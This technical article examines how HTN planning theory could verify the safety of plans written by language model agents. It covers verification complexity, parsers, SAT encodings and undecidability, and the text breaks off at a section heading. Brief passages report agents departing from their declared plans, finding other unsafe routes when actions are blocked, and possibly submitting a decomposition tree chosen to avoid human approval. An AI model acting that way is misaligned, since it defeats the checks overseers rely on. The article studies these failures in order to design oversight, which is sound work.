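# Checking the safety of task decompositions made by language model planners

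## Task decomposition, hierarchical planning and what a safety check would have to show

Goal decomposition means breaking a goal into subtasks, level by level, down to actions that a person or a program can carry out directly. Language model agents, which are programs built around a language model, do this all the time. The model reads a request, then repeatedly calls tools, such as a file system or an email account, and reads the results. A request like "send the client this month's report" doesn't specify any of the tool calls needed to fulfil it, so the model has to choose them. These choices determine which files the agent will open, what it will change and who will receive the result.

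Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that treats such decompositions as mathematical objects. A person writes down in advance the permitted ways of breaking up each task, and a planner builds plans using only those. A language model usually works without such rules. But if it writes down its subtasks before acting, they can be checked before the first irreversible step, and HTN theory has precise definitions of what such a check could establish.

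### How language model agents break up goals

Some agents write the whole plan before they act; others plan a little, act, and plan again. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, calls these proactive and progressive decomposition. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, divide planning more finely, into four modes. A predefined plan is complete before execution and never changes. A sequential plan runs one step at a time, and the agent revises the rest after each observation. In a hierarchical plan, an orchestrating model splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers. In search, the agent writes several candidate plans and executes all of them, including those it will reject, before a judge picks the best outcome.

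A prompt printed in *OneDayAgent* (2026) requires the model to split a task into subtasks that an agent can execute independently and that will run in strict sequence. The model must return them as JSON, with four fields for each subtask: an identifier, a title, a prose description and a list of the other subtasks on which it depends. A formal check needs a statement of what must be true before each subtask starts and what will be true after it. The format has no field for either, and both are hard to recover from prose. Plans that programmers keep alongside their code are even less structured. Of the 85 plan files in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), 54 had a section of implementation steps and 46 had one on files and locations, though 66 of the 85 came from a single repository.

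A to-do list is a plan that the model keeps editing. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a tool for updating its plan, asked for a plan on the first turn and added the current version to the model's input on every later turn. The list raised success for weaker models. For stronger models, it mainly cut cost by removing redundant checks after an edit, and changed accuracy little. The newest models may work without a list. Anthropic says its coding agent Claude Code offers the to-do tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, and that later models track multi-step work without a written list unless a developer opts in. This makes decompositions harder to check, because without a written one there is nothing to inspect before the tool calls.

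Delegating subtasks to sub-agents adds levels to the hierarchy. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a sub-agent in Claude Code works in its own context window, with its own instructions, tools and permissions, and returns only a summary. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default nesting depth of 1 for the coding agent Codex, so by default a main agent can start sub-agents but they cannot start their own. If one sub-agent gathers a file and another emails it, neither necessarily has the whole sequence in its context, and the main agent receives only their two summaries.

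In most of these arrangements the decomposition exists only as a series of decisions made turn by turn, but there are exceptions. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends a plan mode in which Codex gathers context and asks questions before implementing anything. In Claude Code the model can write a script that contains the loops, branches and calls to sub-agents. A user can read the script before approving the run, although Anthropic notes that some modes skip the approval prompt. Such a script is closer to a formal object than a list of titles is, though its instructions to each sub-agent are still prose.

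Plans can also change during execution. The agent in *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) replans only the affected subtask, but even then, approval of the original plan does not cover the revised one.

Agents also do not always carry out the plans they write. Oota and colleagues had three models declare plans, then passed each plan to a generic loop that chose every step based on the latest observation. They counted a plan as kept if all the steps they could score occurred in the declared order. The models kept between 12.1% and 25.4% of their plans on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and between 42.2% and 67.9% on WebArena, a set of web tasks. Long plans were kept least often. On Mind2Web, another web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept 39.2% of plans with four or five steps and 5.9% of those with more than ten. The test was also lenient as a measure of safety, because an agent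 that emailed a confidential file between two declared steps would still have passed. Executors that force the agent to follow the declared structure close this gap between plan and execution by design. They also raised task success from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Checking a plan in advance therefore makes sense only if some mechanism holds the agent to the plan.

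### HTN planning from the ground up

*An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces hierarchical task network (HTN) planning to the planners NOAH, from 1975, and Nonlin, from 1976. UMCP followed in 1994 and SHOP in 1999. SHOP contributed most to HTN planning's reputation for solving complex problems quickly when given well-written domain knowledge.

Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2020), in *HDDL*, set out the basic definitions for a common input language for HTN planners. They begin with facts, such as "the file holds personal data". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact missing from the set is false. An action has a precondition, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. If the state s satisfies the precondition of the action a, then a is executable in s and leads to the state

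γ(s, a) = (s \ eff⁻(a)) ∪ eff⁺(a).

To compute γ(s, a), we remove from s the facts that a makes false, then add those it makes true. If the precondition of a does not hold in s, γ(s, a) is undefined.

A compound task is only a name and has no effects of its own. A method gives one permitted way to replace it with subtasks, which may be actions or further compound tasks. The subtasks form a task network, a triple (I, ≺, α), where I is a set of identifiers, ≺ is the relation "must come before", and α assigns a task to each identifier, so that the same task can occur twice in one network. The JSON list in *OneDayAgent* has nearly the same structure, with dependencies in place of ≺, but it lacks the theory's preconditions and effects.

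The planner decomposes a task by replacing it in the network with the subtasks of a method, each of which inherits the task's ordering relations. If writing a report must come before archiving it, every subtask of writing the report must also come before archiving it. The planner repeats this until only actions remain. The decomposition tree records which method the planner used for each task, with the initial task at the root and the actions as leaves. The tasks, actions and methods together make up the hierarchy.

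A total order puts all subtasks in a fixed sequence, whereas a partial order lets some of them run in any sequence or interleave. A linearisation is one full sequence of actions that respects the partial order. Ten actions with no ordering between them have 10! (3,628,800) linearisations.

*An Introduction to Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Planning* (Bercher and Höller, 2018) gives three conditions for a task network to count as a solution: the planner must reach it from the initial task by applying methods, it must contain only actions, and at least one of its linearisations must be executable from the initial state. The paper stresses two differences from classical planning. First, a classical planner looks for any sequence of actions that leads to a goal state, while an HTN planner has tasks to perform and may have no goal state. Second, an HTN planner cannot insert an action just because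 it would be useful; every action has to come from a method. The second difference makes the theory interesting for safety, because whoever writes the methods limits what any plan can contain.

The word "goal" can be confusing here because users give agents goals, while HTN planners receive tasks. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) treats tasks as procedural goals, which specify a procedure to carry out rather than a state to reach. "Send the client this month's report" is a procedural goal.

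### The task Report

Let Report be the compound task of preparing a file and delivering it to an outside client. Three actions are available.

| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| collect | none | file, personal | nothing |
| redact | file | nothing | personal |
| send | file | sent | nothing |

The fact "file" means that the report file exists, "personal" that it holds personal data, and "sent" that the client has received it. At the start none of these is true. Report has two methods, both totally ordered, with these decomposition trees:

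```
Report   (method: with-redaction)
├── collect
├── redact
└── send

Report   (method: direct)
├── collect
└── send
```

Under with-redaction, the state goes from the empty set to {file, personal}, then to {file}, then to {file, sent}. Under direct, it goes from the empty set to {file, personal}, then to {file, personal, sent}. Every precondition holds when its action begins, so both plans are solutions in the full HTN sense. If we add a rule that send must never happen while the file holds personal data, the plan from direct breaks the rule but still meets the definition of a solution.

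Partial ordering makes safety harder to check. Suppose with-redaction required only that collect come first and left redact and send unordered. The network would then have two linearisations: collect, redact, send; and collect, send, redact. Both are executable, but the second breaks the rule by sending before redacting. In HTN theory, one executable linearisation is enough for the network to be accepted, but a safety check has to cover every order in which the actions may run.

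Methods that are safe on their own can also interfere with each other. For example, suppose two Report tasks act on the same file, with no ordering between them, and each is decomposed by the original with-redaction method. One linearisation begins collect, redact, collect, send, so the second task's collect puts the personal data back just before the first task sends the file. Two sub-agents working in parallel could produce this sequence even if each followed its own plan exactly.

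### Safety, completion and single steps

The rule about send is a safety property, a condition that no execution may break at any point. Formally, a property is the set of executions that satisfy it. It is a safety property if every execution outside the set begins with a bad prefix, a finite sequence that no continuation can extend to an execution in the set. For Report, the sequence collect, send is a bad prefix because running redact afterwards does not help once the client has the data.

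Task completion is a different kind of property. "The client eventually receives the report" has no bad prefix, because after any finite number of steps the agent might still send it. (With a finished plan, one can check whether the report is sent.) An agent that never sends anything obeys the safety rule but doesn't complete the task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, make the same distinction and define their central safety property so that it does not depend on whether the agent finishes its task.

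A check that does nothing but block can for this reason look effective and achieve little. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, report a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correctly completed in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. That is one study in one domain, but it is reason enough to want a measure like the one they adopt, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and safely. (They use "safety property" more loosely, for any formula of temporal logic, which would take in eventual completion as well.)

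A permission list would pass every step of Report, because the agent needs to collect data, is allowed to redact it, and must send the report to complete the task. The plan "collect, send" therefore contains only permitted actions but still breaks the rule. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes the same pattern in an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. A check whose only input is the name of the current action must give "send" the same verdict in both Report plans, and Zhu and Wang prove that allowlists without memory fail for this reason.

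Checking step by step can still work if the rule is written into the action, by adding the absence of "personal" to the precondition of send. The plan from direct would then not be executable, and so would not be a solution. This works when the rule concerns the state at the moment of one action and the model of the world contains the relevant fact. But if the new precondition is checked only at run time, it stops the agent after collect has already happened. That is harmless in Report, but it would not be if the earlier step had deleted the original records. A check on the whole decomposition can reject the plan before anything runs.

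The model in *SafetyDrift* records the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. The sensitivity level can never fall, so redact makes no difference in such a model. Both Report plans end in the same state, and if one counts as a leak, so does the other. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their classifier works at the level of tools and cannot detect whether the agent cleaned the text of an email before sending it.

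### Three questions about a decomposition

Checking a task decomposition can involve three questions that require different information. The first is whether the hierarchy allows a given plan. Plan verification answers this by deciding whether some choice of methods produces the plan's sequence of actions. The second is whether that plan is safe, which depends on the initial state, the actions and a specification (a formal statement of the rule), but not on the methods. The third is whether every plan that the hierarchy allows is safe. This question is about the methods themselves and can be asked before any particular plan exists.

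Four sequences, all of them executable, show that a plan can pass either of the tests on single plans and fail the other.

| Sequence | Does the hierarchy allow it? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|
| collect, redact, send | yes | yes |
| collect, send | yes | no |
| collect, redact, redact, send | no | yes |
| collect, send, redact | no | no |

The answer is no for the whole hierarchy because it allows the sequence `collect`, `send`. Deleting the method `direct` changes the answer to yes, at least for a single `Report` that starts from the empty state.

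If every plan that the hierarchy allows is safe, a plan that passes verification needs no safety check of its own. People could examine the methods carefully once, then test each new plan only for conformity. They could not in general show that every allowed plan is safe by listing the plans, because methods can be recursive. In the transport example that Höller and colleagues use, one way to get to a place is to get to an intermediate place and then drive on, so there is no limit to the length of a plan.

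All this assumes a hierarchy, which an agent prompted as in *OneDayAgent* does not have. The model generates a decomposition for each task and may decompose the same task differently next time. For such an agent, we can check only whether a particular plan is safe, and even then somebody must supply preconditions and effects for the subtasks. We can ask what a hierarchy allows only once people write methods beforehand or a system stores the ones a model proposes.

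## Checking one finished plan against a hierarchy

A plan verifier takes a hierarchy, an initial state, an initial task and a finished sequence of actions. It decides whether the methods can turn the initial task into a network of actions that has this sequence as an executable linearisation. Verification is trivial in classical planning, where a program runs through the actions, tests each precondition and checks the final state. An HTN verifier has to do this too, but it must also find methods that produce the plan, because the plan usually lists only the actions and not where each one came from.

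### Why finding the methods is hard

Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved that checking a finished plan against a hierarchy is NP-complete (*On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*). A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it quickly. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time on all inputs.

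The short proof here is the decomposition itself. A method may have only one subtask or none, so a planner could go on decomposing forever without adding an action, but Behnke and colleagues showed that this is never necessary. By their bound, which they corrected in 2017, a plan of n actions needs at most 2n(|C| + 1) decomposition steps, where |C| is the number of compound tasks.

The hardness proof reduces the vertex cover problem to plan verification. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph, and deciding whether a graph has one with at most k vertices is NP-complete. For a graph with v vertices and e edges, the hierarchy has one action per vertex, with no preconditions or effects. The initial task breaks into unordered compound tasks of three kinds.

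| Compound task | Number of copies | What its methods produce |
|---|---|---|
| edge | one for each edge | one action, for either end of that edge |
| leave-out | v − k | e copies of the action for one vertex |
| filler | (k − 1) × e | one action, for any vertex |

The plan to verify contains the action for each vertex exactly e times. Each leave-out task uses up all e copies of one vertex's action. Together, these tasks remove v − k vertices, so the edge tasks can only use actions for the remaining k. If every edge task can be assigned an action, the vertices for those actions form a cover.

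A triangle with corners a, b and c has three edges, so the plan is a, a, a, b, b, b, c, c, c. For k = 2, the single leave-out task uses the three a's. The edges ab and bc each use one b, the edge ac uses one c, and three fillers supply the remaining b and two c's. The hierarchy therefore allows the plan, and b and c do cover the triangle. For k = 1, two leave-out tasks remove two corners, say a and b. This leaves no step for the edge ab, so the hierarchy does not allow the plan.

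No action in this construction changes the world, so the only difficulty is working out which task each action belongs to. The proof therefore also covers hierarchies that look very simple, with no preconditions or effects, no ordering in the methods, no recursion, and only two levels of decomposition. *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) showed that the problem stays NP-complete even without decomposition, when the initial network consists only of actions. The verifier then only has to decide whether the sequence is a linearisation of that network, but if the same action occurs many times, there are many ways to match the two. *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?* (Lin and Bercher, 2023) had already proved this matching problem NP-complete.

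### What a fixed order or a decomposition tree changes

The difficulty disappears if the initial network and all methods are totally ordered. The hierarchy is then a context-free grammar, the kind that defines the syntax of programming languages. Compound tasks correspond to phrases, actions to words and methods to grammar rules, so verifying a plan means parsing a sentence, which takes time cubic in the sentence's length. Both methods for Report are totally ordered.

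A record of the decomposition can also help, but researchers seem to disagree about how much. Behnke and colleagues state that the problem remains NP-complete when the verifier receives the decompositions. *Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems* (Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues, 2022) states that the problem can be solved in polynomial time given the decomposition steps, and that the 2020 International Planning Competition required planners to return the steps for this reason.

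The two statements assume different inputs. In the 2015 setting, the verifier gets a plan and a list of decompositions. It applies the decompositions to obtain a task network, then must match the tasks in that network to those in the plan. Their identifiers are unrelated, so any "redact" in the network could correspond to any "redact" in the plan. Behnke and colleagues proved that this matching is NP-complete for partially ordered plans, even when the plan is known to be executable. The problem is still NP-complete when the plan is a sequence, even in the case studied by Lin, Olz and colleagues, where there are no decompositions to supply. Höller and colleagues describe the steps only as the chosen methods. Unless P = NP, their statement holds only if the record also gives the position in the plan of each leaf of the decomposition tree.

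If each leaf is numbered with its position in the plan, the check is routine. The verifier confirms that the root is the initial task, that each inner node and its children match a method, that every position in the plan belongs to exactly one leaf, and that the plan respects the ordering in the methods. Then it runs the actions from the initial state and tests their preconditions. If no action occurs twice in the plan, the numbers are unnecessary because each leaf can match only one position. They matter when actions repeat, as when two Report tasks run in parallel and produce collect, redact, collect, send, redact, send. If the tree assigns positions 1, 2 and 4 to one Report and 3, 5 and 6 to the other, the verifier doesn't have to search for which actions belong to which task.

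### Parsing a plan

When a plan comes without its tree, a verifier has to find one. Parsers do this from the bottom up. The verifier in Barták, Ondrčková and colleagues (2021), *On the Verification of Totally-Ordered HTN Plans*, starts with the single actions and looks for methods whose subtasks it has already found. It combines these subtasks into a larger task if no two of them use the same action and the method's constraints hold. It accepts the plan when some task covers all of it. (The parser doesn't need to know the initial task, which also makes it useful for recovering an unknown goal from actions.)

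With partial order, the actions of one task may be interleaved with those of others, so the parser may have to consider exponentially many subsets of the plan. With total order, each task covers an unbroken stretch of the plan. A plan of n actions has about n²/2 stretches, so for t tasks the parser generates at most on the order of t × n² combinations of task and stretch. Barták and colleagues restricted an existing parser to total order and ran both versions on 10,963 competition plans, with a limit of ten minutes per plan. The original parser solved 2,443 plans and the restricted version solved 8,870. The longest plan that the restricted version verified had 4,095 actions.

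This parser can also enforce a condition that must hold from the last action of one subtask to the first action of another, which is close to a safety rule. Suppose that redact made a fact "clean" true, that collect made it false, and that with-redaction required "clean" to hold from redact until send. The parser's general version, which handles partial order, would then reject the plan of the two parallel Reports above, because the second collect falls between the first redact and the first send. But the parser enforces such a condition only for methods that include it, and the method direct has none.

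The Cocke–Younger–Kasami (CYK) algorithm, a standard parser for context-free grammars, searches more systematically. Lin, Behnke and colleagues (2023), in *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions*, adapted it to hierarchies. It fills in a table whose entry A[i, j] contains every task that can produce exactly the actions from position i to position j. Each single action goes into its own entry. For a longer stretch, the algorithm tries every place to cut it in two and looks for a method that fits both parts:

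A[i, j] = { c : a method replaces c with c₁ then c₂, with c₁ ∈ A[i, k] and c₂ ∈ A[k+1, j] for some i ≤ k < j }.

This works only if no method has more than two subtasks, so we must split with-redaction. We add a compound task Finish, which becomes redact then send, and change with-redaction to replace Report with collect then Finish. This gives the following table for collect, redact, send.

| | to 1 (collect) | to 2 (redact) | to 3 (send) |
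|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 (collect) | collect | empty | Report |
| from 2 (redact) | | redact | Finish |
| from 3 (send) | | | send |

No method produces only collect then redact, so A[1, 2] is empty. Finish decomposes into redact then send, so A[2, 3] contains Finish. For the whole plan, a cut after position 1 gives collect and Finish. The method with-redaction decomposes Report into these two tasks, so Report is in A[1, 3]. A cut after position 2 gives no further tasks because A[1, 2] is empty. Report is the initial task, so the verifier accepts the plan.

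Splitting long methods makes the hierarchy only linearly larger. The textbook algorithm also eliminates methods with one subtask or none before filling the table. This can make the hierarchy quadratically larger, so Lin and colleagues handle those methods while filling the table instead. The total time is proportional to |M| × n³, where |M| is the number of methods. In planning, |M| can exceed 10,000 while n is usually below 1,000, so the verifier keeps an index from pairs of subtasks to methods instead of trying every method at every cut.

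Many hierarchies also have method preconditions, which an ordinary grammar cannot express. Before the CYK verifier adds a task to A[i, j], it tests the method's precondition in the state just before action i. Under partial order, it is less obvious when to test the precondition, and *But It Was True When I Checked* (2026) proposes that whoever writes a hierarchy declare which meaning of a precondition they intend. When Höller and colleagues deleted all method preconditions from the totally ordered competition problems, 343 of the 1,406 invalid plans became valid, so a verifier that ignored preconditions would have wrongly accepted about a quarter of the invalid plans.

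### Translating the problem for another program

The first HTN plan verifier translated the question into propositional logic. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2017), in *This Is a Solution! (. . . but Is It though?)*, wrote a formula that can be made true exactly when a suitable decomposition tree exists, then gave it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that make a formula true. The formula describes the tree in layers, with the initial tasks at the top and the plan at the bottom. Variables record which task stands at each position, which method applies to it and which tasks in the next layer are its children. The plan collect, redact, send needs only one layer below Report.

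The translation needs a limit on the height of the tree. The general bound from 2015 is so loose that in many cases the formula would have well over a billion clauses. Better estimates lowered the limit by a factor of up to 1,000. In Monroe, a plan recognition benchmark, the limit fell from as much as 11,032 to at most 8.

The verifier finished within 451 seconds on all 101 valid plans, which came from five domains and had up to about 35 actions. It took more than 100 seconds on only four of them. It rejected random sequences in under 120 seconds. Sequences that differed from a valid plan in a single action were harder, and the slowest took 1,123 seconds. The times for these near-valid sequences are more relevant to a safety check, because a mistaken or manipulated plan is likely to resemble a valid one.

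Höller and colleagues turned plan verification into a planning problem, so that any HTN planner can serve as a verifier. For a plan of n actions, they add the facts f₀ to fₙ as a counter, with f₀ true at the start and fₙ as the goal. They then make a numbered copy of the action at each position i, which requires f₍ᵢ₋₁₎, makes it false and makes fᵢ true. They also give every original action a precondition that can never hold, so the only executable sequence that reaches the goal is the given plan. New methods allow each occurrence of an action in the hierarchy to be replaced by any of that action's numbered copies. The altered problem has a solution exactly when the original hierarchy allows the plan.

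Höller and colleagues point out that their planners return the decomposition steps with each solution, and that a much simpler program can check those steps. This check would expose a wrong acceptance, so accepting a plan doesn't require replacing trust in one complicated planner with trust in another. When the planner finds no solution, there is nothing comparable to check, but a wrong rejection is the less serious error for a safety gate.

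In 2023 Lin, Behnke and Bercher returned to SAT with a more compact formula, described in *Accelerating SAT-Based HTN Plan Verification by Exploiting Data Structures from HTN Planning*. Their method stores all decomposition trees up to a given height in one overlapping tree and the ordering of their leaves in one graph. The formula selects a tree and assigns each action of the plan to a leaf without violating the ordering. The verifier starts at height 1 and increases the height until it finds a tree or reaches the bound. An earlier version, in *Exploiting Solution Order Graphs and Path Decomposition Trees* (2022), solved 879 of 881 plans, while a new implementation of the 2017 encoding solved 556. The 2022 version solved more than 70% of them within a second, compared with about 20% for the older encoding.

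The table gives the largest comparisons. All of them use plans from the 2020 competition or altered versions of those plans, with a limit of ten minutes and 8 GB of memory per plan.

| Verifier | Ordering | Valid plans solved | Invalid plans solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | total | 9,158 of 10,961 | 1,301 of 1,406 |
| Compilation into planning | total | 10,925 of 10,961 | 1,364 of 1,406 |
| CYK | total | 10,917 of 10,961 | 1,406 of 1,406 |
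| Compilation, forward-search planner | partial | 1,115 of 1,211 | 300 of 339 |
| Compilation, SAT-based planner | partial | 1,201 of 1,211 | 64 of 339 |
| SAT encoding of 2023 | partial | 1,206 of 1,211 | 339 of 339 |

The column for invalid plans matters most for safety, and it shows the differences between the verifiers more clearly. Compilation with a SAT-based planner recognises almost every valid plan, but the 64 invalid plans it rejected all contained actions that don't exist in the problem, which a simple check beforehand would have caught. The planner's designers had optimised it for problems that have solutions. Lin, Behnke and Bercher made most of the other invalid plans by adding an action to a valid plan, deleting one or swapping two. Their own verifier rejected all of them with a tight bound on the tree's height, but solved 317 with the loose bound. A safety gate built on any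 of these programs would have to treat a timeout as a rejection.

### Hierarchies with variables

Nearly all these verifiers first ground the hierarchy, which means replacing each variable with every object it could stand for. If the send action takes a file, a recipient and a channel, then 100 files, 100 recipients and 5 channels give 50,000 grounded actions. The number of actions grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

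Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025) determined in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* how hard it is to verify a plan against the original, ungrounded description. The general problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. If every method has at least one subtask, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory suffices, though the time may still be exponential. In the 2023 competition, 11 of 24 totally ordered domains and 8 of 11 partially ordered ones met this condition. Both complexity results hold with or without total order, although total order makes grounded verification easy.

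In the hardness proof, the difficulty comes from a single compound task whose parameters hold the entire memory of a Turing machine. Each method changes one cell, so the decomposition of a plan with at most one action can contain an enormously long computation. A hierarchy for office tasks has only three or four parameters per task and method, so grounding it increases its size at most polynomially.

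The results suggest that a verifier could gain by not grounding, since grounding may produce an exponentially large input and the problem is still NP-complete afterward. Lauer and colleagues prove bounds but don't build such a verifier. The only existing verifier that works without grounding is a parser from 2020. Lauer and colleagues cite Ondrčková, Barták and colleagues (2023), *Lessons Learned from the CYK Algorithm for Parsing-based Verification of Hierarchical Plans*, as evidence that even this parser benefits from grounding.

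### Why an allowed plan may be unsafe

The CYK table entry for the whole plan (*collect*, *send*) contains *Report*, because the method *direct* produces exactly these two actions. The verifier therefore accepts this unsafe plan, and a faster or more reliable verifier would also accept it.

For a single sequence of actions, safety is easier to check than whether the sequence fits the hierarchy. A program can compute the state after each action and test whether "personal" is true before every send. This takes one pass through the plan, while finding the methods that produce it may take exponential time. If people can write down every rule that matters, and the domain model contains every fact the rules mention, plan verification adds nothing to the safety of that sequence.

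Verifying a plan against a hierarchy can catch unsafe steps that rules about individual actions miss. Suppose a company has approved the procedure with-redaction for the task Report, and an agent proposes collect, redact, upload, send, where upload copies the file to a public server. The plan doesn't break the rule about send, but the verifier rejects it because no method for Report contains upload. A list of permitted tools would also stop upload if no task needed it. If another task does need it, the list has to permit it everywhere, while the hierarchy permits it only within that task.

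Membership in a hierarchy shows that a plan is safe only if the hierarchy's methods allow no unsafe plans. People who notice a bad plan can correct the hierarchy. Lin and Bercher studied how to change a model so that it allows every plan on one list and none on another. The complexity of the variants they considered ranges from NP to Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. A recursive hierarchy may still allow infinitely many unsafe plans that are not on the list of forbidden plans.

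A verdict also applies only to the sequence the verifier checked. If an agent passes the subtasks to workers that run in parallel, the actions may occur in a different order. In 2017, Behnke and colleagues used a stricter definition of a solution, which requires every linearisation to be executable. That would rule out plans that fail in some orders, but it would still allow redact and send to run in either order.

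### Asking an agent for the tree

An agent that breaks its goal down level by level has already chosen a method for each task by the time it has a plan. If it must use a fixed hierarchy, a developer can require it to report those choices, which takes only a few more lines of output:

```
1  collect
2  redact
3  send
4  Report, by with-redaction, from 1 2 3
```

Line 4 supplies both the method and the positions of its actions, so the check takes polynomial time even when the methods are partially ordered. The model that wrote the tree doesn't have to be reliable, because the check fails if the tree names a method that doesn't exist, leaves out an action or gives the wrong order. At worst, a faulty tree makes the verifier reject a plan that the hierarchy allows. The agent can then try again, or a slower verifier can search for a correct tree.

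Supplying the tree is sometimes awkward. Höller and colleagues mention that planners often transform a problem before solving it and would have to undo each transformation to produce the tree, and that a program which improves a finished plan may no longer have a decomposition for the result. Language model agents have a similar problem when they edit a to-do list during a task, because each edit would require a new tree and a new check. A plan may also have several valid trees. If a company required human approval for some methods and not for others, an agent could submit whichever tree avoided the approval, so the rule would have to apply to every tree that fits the plan.

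Agents that alternate between planning and acting raise a more basic difficulty, because they can show only the beginning of a plan. Behnke and colleagues proved that whether any solution starts with a given sequence of actions is only semi-decidable in general. A search will find such a solution if one exists but may otherwise run forever. Some restricted classes of hierarchy avoid this problem. An agent can avoid it in any hierarchy by submitting its complete plan and decomposition tree before the first tool call. If it decomposes tasks as it goes, it may be unable to prove that its plan was allowed until all the actions have run.

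## Checking every plan that a hierarchy allows

Verifying one plan is NP-complete, but a program can always do it given enough time. Checking every plan that a hierarchy allows is harder because recursive methods may allow infinitely many plans, and no program can decide for every such hierarchy whether all its plans are safe. A program can decide this for several kinds of hierarchy, using one check that can cover infinitely many plans.

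### Two grammars in one hierarchy

The limit follows from a result about plan existence, the problem of deciding whether a hierarchy allows any plan. In *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) proved that this problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm gives the right answer for every hierarchy. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether two context-free grammars generate any string in common, which was already known to be undecidable.

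Methods can easily express a single grammar, because a totally ordered hierarchy is already a grammar. Forcing two grammars to produce the same string is harder. Suppose the first grammar replaces S with a S b or with a b, so it generates ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The second replaces T with a b T or with a b, so it generates ab, abab, ababab and so on, and shares only the string ab with the first.

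Erol and colleagues turn each letter into two actions, one for each grammar. The facts "has-a" and "has-b" record which letter the first grammar has just produced, and "turn" is true when that grammar may produce another. At the start, only "turn" is true.

| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| write-a | turn | has-a | turn |
| match-a | has-a, and not turn | turn | has-a |
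| write-b | turn | has-b | turn |
| match-b | has-b, and not turn | turn | has-b |

The rules of the first grammar become methods that contain write actions, so one method replaces S with write-a, S, write-b. The rules of the second grammar become methods that contain match actions. The initial network contains S and T with no ordering between them, followed by a final action that requires "turn".

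After write-a, "turn" is false, so S cannot write another letter until T runs match-a. In every plan, therefore, T matches each letter right after S writes it. The string ab gives the plan write-a, match-a, write-b, match-b, followed by the last action. If S produces aabb and T produces abab, execution gets stuck after write-a, match-a, write-a, because T's next action is match-b and "has-b" is false. The hierarchy allows a plan exactly when the two grammars share a string, so an algorithm for plan existence would also solve the grammar problem.

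Only three states are reachable here, one for each fact. In classical planning, a finite number of states makes plan existence decidable, because the planner only has to consider plans without repeated states. If a plan visits the same state twice, the planner can remove the actions between the two visits. An HTN planner cannot do this, because the methods may require those actions. The tasks waiting to be executed act as a memory with no fixed size, and two interleaved tasks give two such memories.

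The methods can be very simple. In the construction by Erol and colleagues, each method has at most two subtasks in a fixed order, and the only freedom is in how S and T interleave. Tang and Bercher (2026) proved in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems* that two unordered compound tasks are enough, even if every method is either empty or consists of one action and one compound task in a fixed order. Fixing the library of methods does not always help either, because Erol and colleagues showed that for some fixed sets of actions and methods with variables, no algorithm can decide plan existence for every initial state and task.

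### From plan existence to safety

An algorithm that decides whether every plan a hierarchy allows is safe could also decide whether a hierarchy allows any plan. Given any hierarchy with a goal task G, we can add an action called forbidden that has no preconditions or effects. The new initial network is G followed by forbidden, and the safety rule is that forbidden must never happen. An execution can reach forbidden only after completing G, and forbidden can follow any plan for G. The new hierarchy is therefore safe exactly when the old one allows no plan.

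Removing all preconditions and effects from the actions makes it much easier to decide whether a plan exists. Höller, Behnke and colleagues noted in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (2014) that the problem is then in NP, even with recursion and partial order. But safety stays undecidable, because a rule about the order of actions can replace the preconditions. In the grammar example, the rule could be that forbidden must not follow a sequence in which every write comes directly before its match.

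An unsafe hierarchy is easier to recognise than a safe one. A program can list everything that one decomposition step produces, then everything that two steps produce, and so on. Whenever it obtains a network of actions, it checks every linearisation. Each plan is produced in a finite number of decomposition steps, so the program eventually finds an unsafe plan if there is one. If the hierarchy is safe and allows infinitely many plans, the search never ends, and stopping it early does not prove that the remaining plans are safe.

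No program can eventually confirm the safety of every safe hierarchy. If one could, we could run it alongside the search for violations, and one of the two would always stop with an answer. Together they would decide safety for every hierarchy, which is impossible.

It may still be easy to prove that a particular hierarchy is safe. For example, if the precondition of send requires that "personal" be absent, the hierarchy is safe however recursive its methods are. A developer could also ignore the methods and check whether any executable sequence of actions breaks the rule. If none does, every hierarchy built from those actions is safe. Report fails this test even without the method direct, because the sequence collect, send is executable whether or not a method produces it. The test therefore gives a false alarm whenever safety depends on the methods.

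### Hierarchies that an algorithm can check

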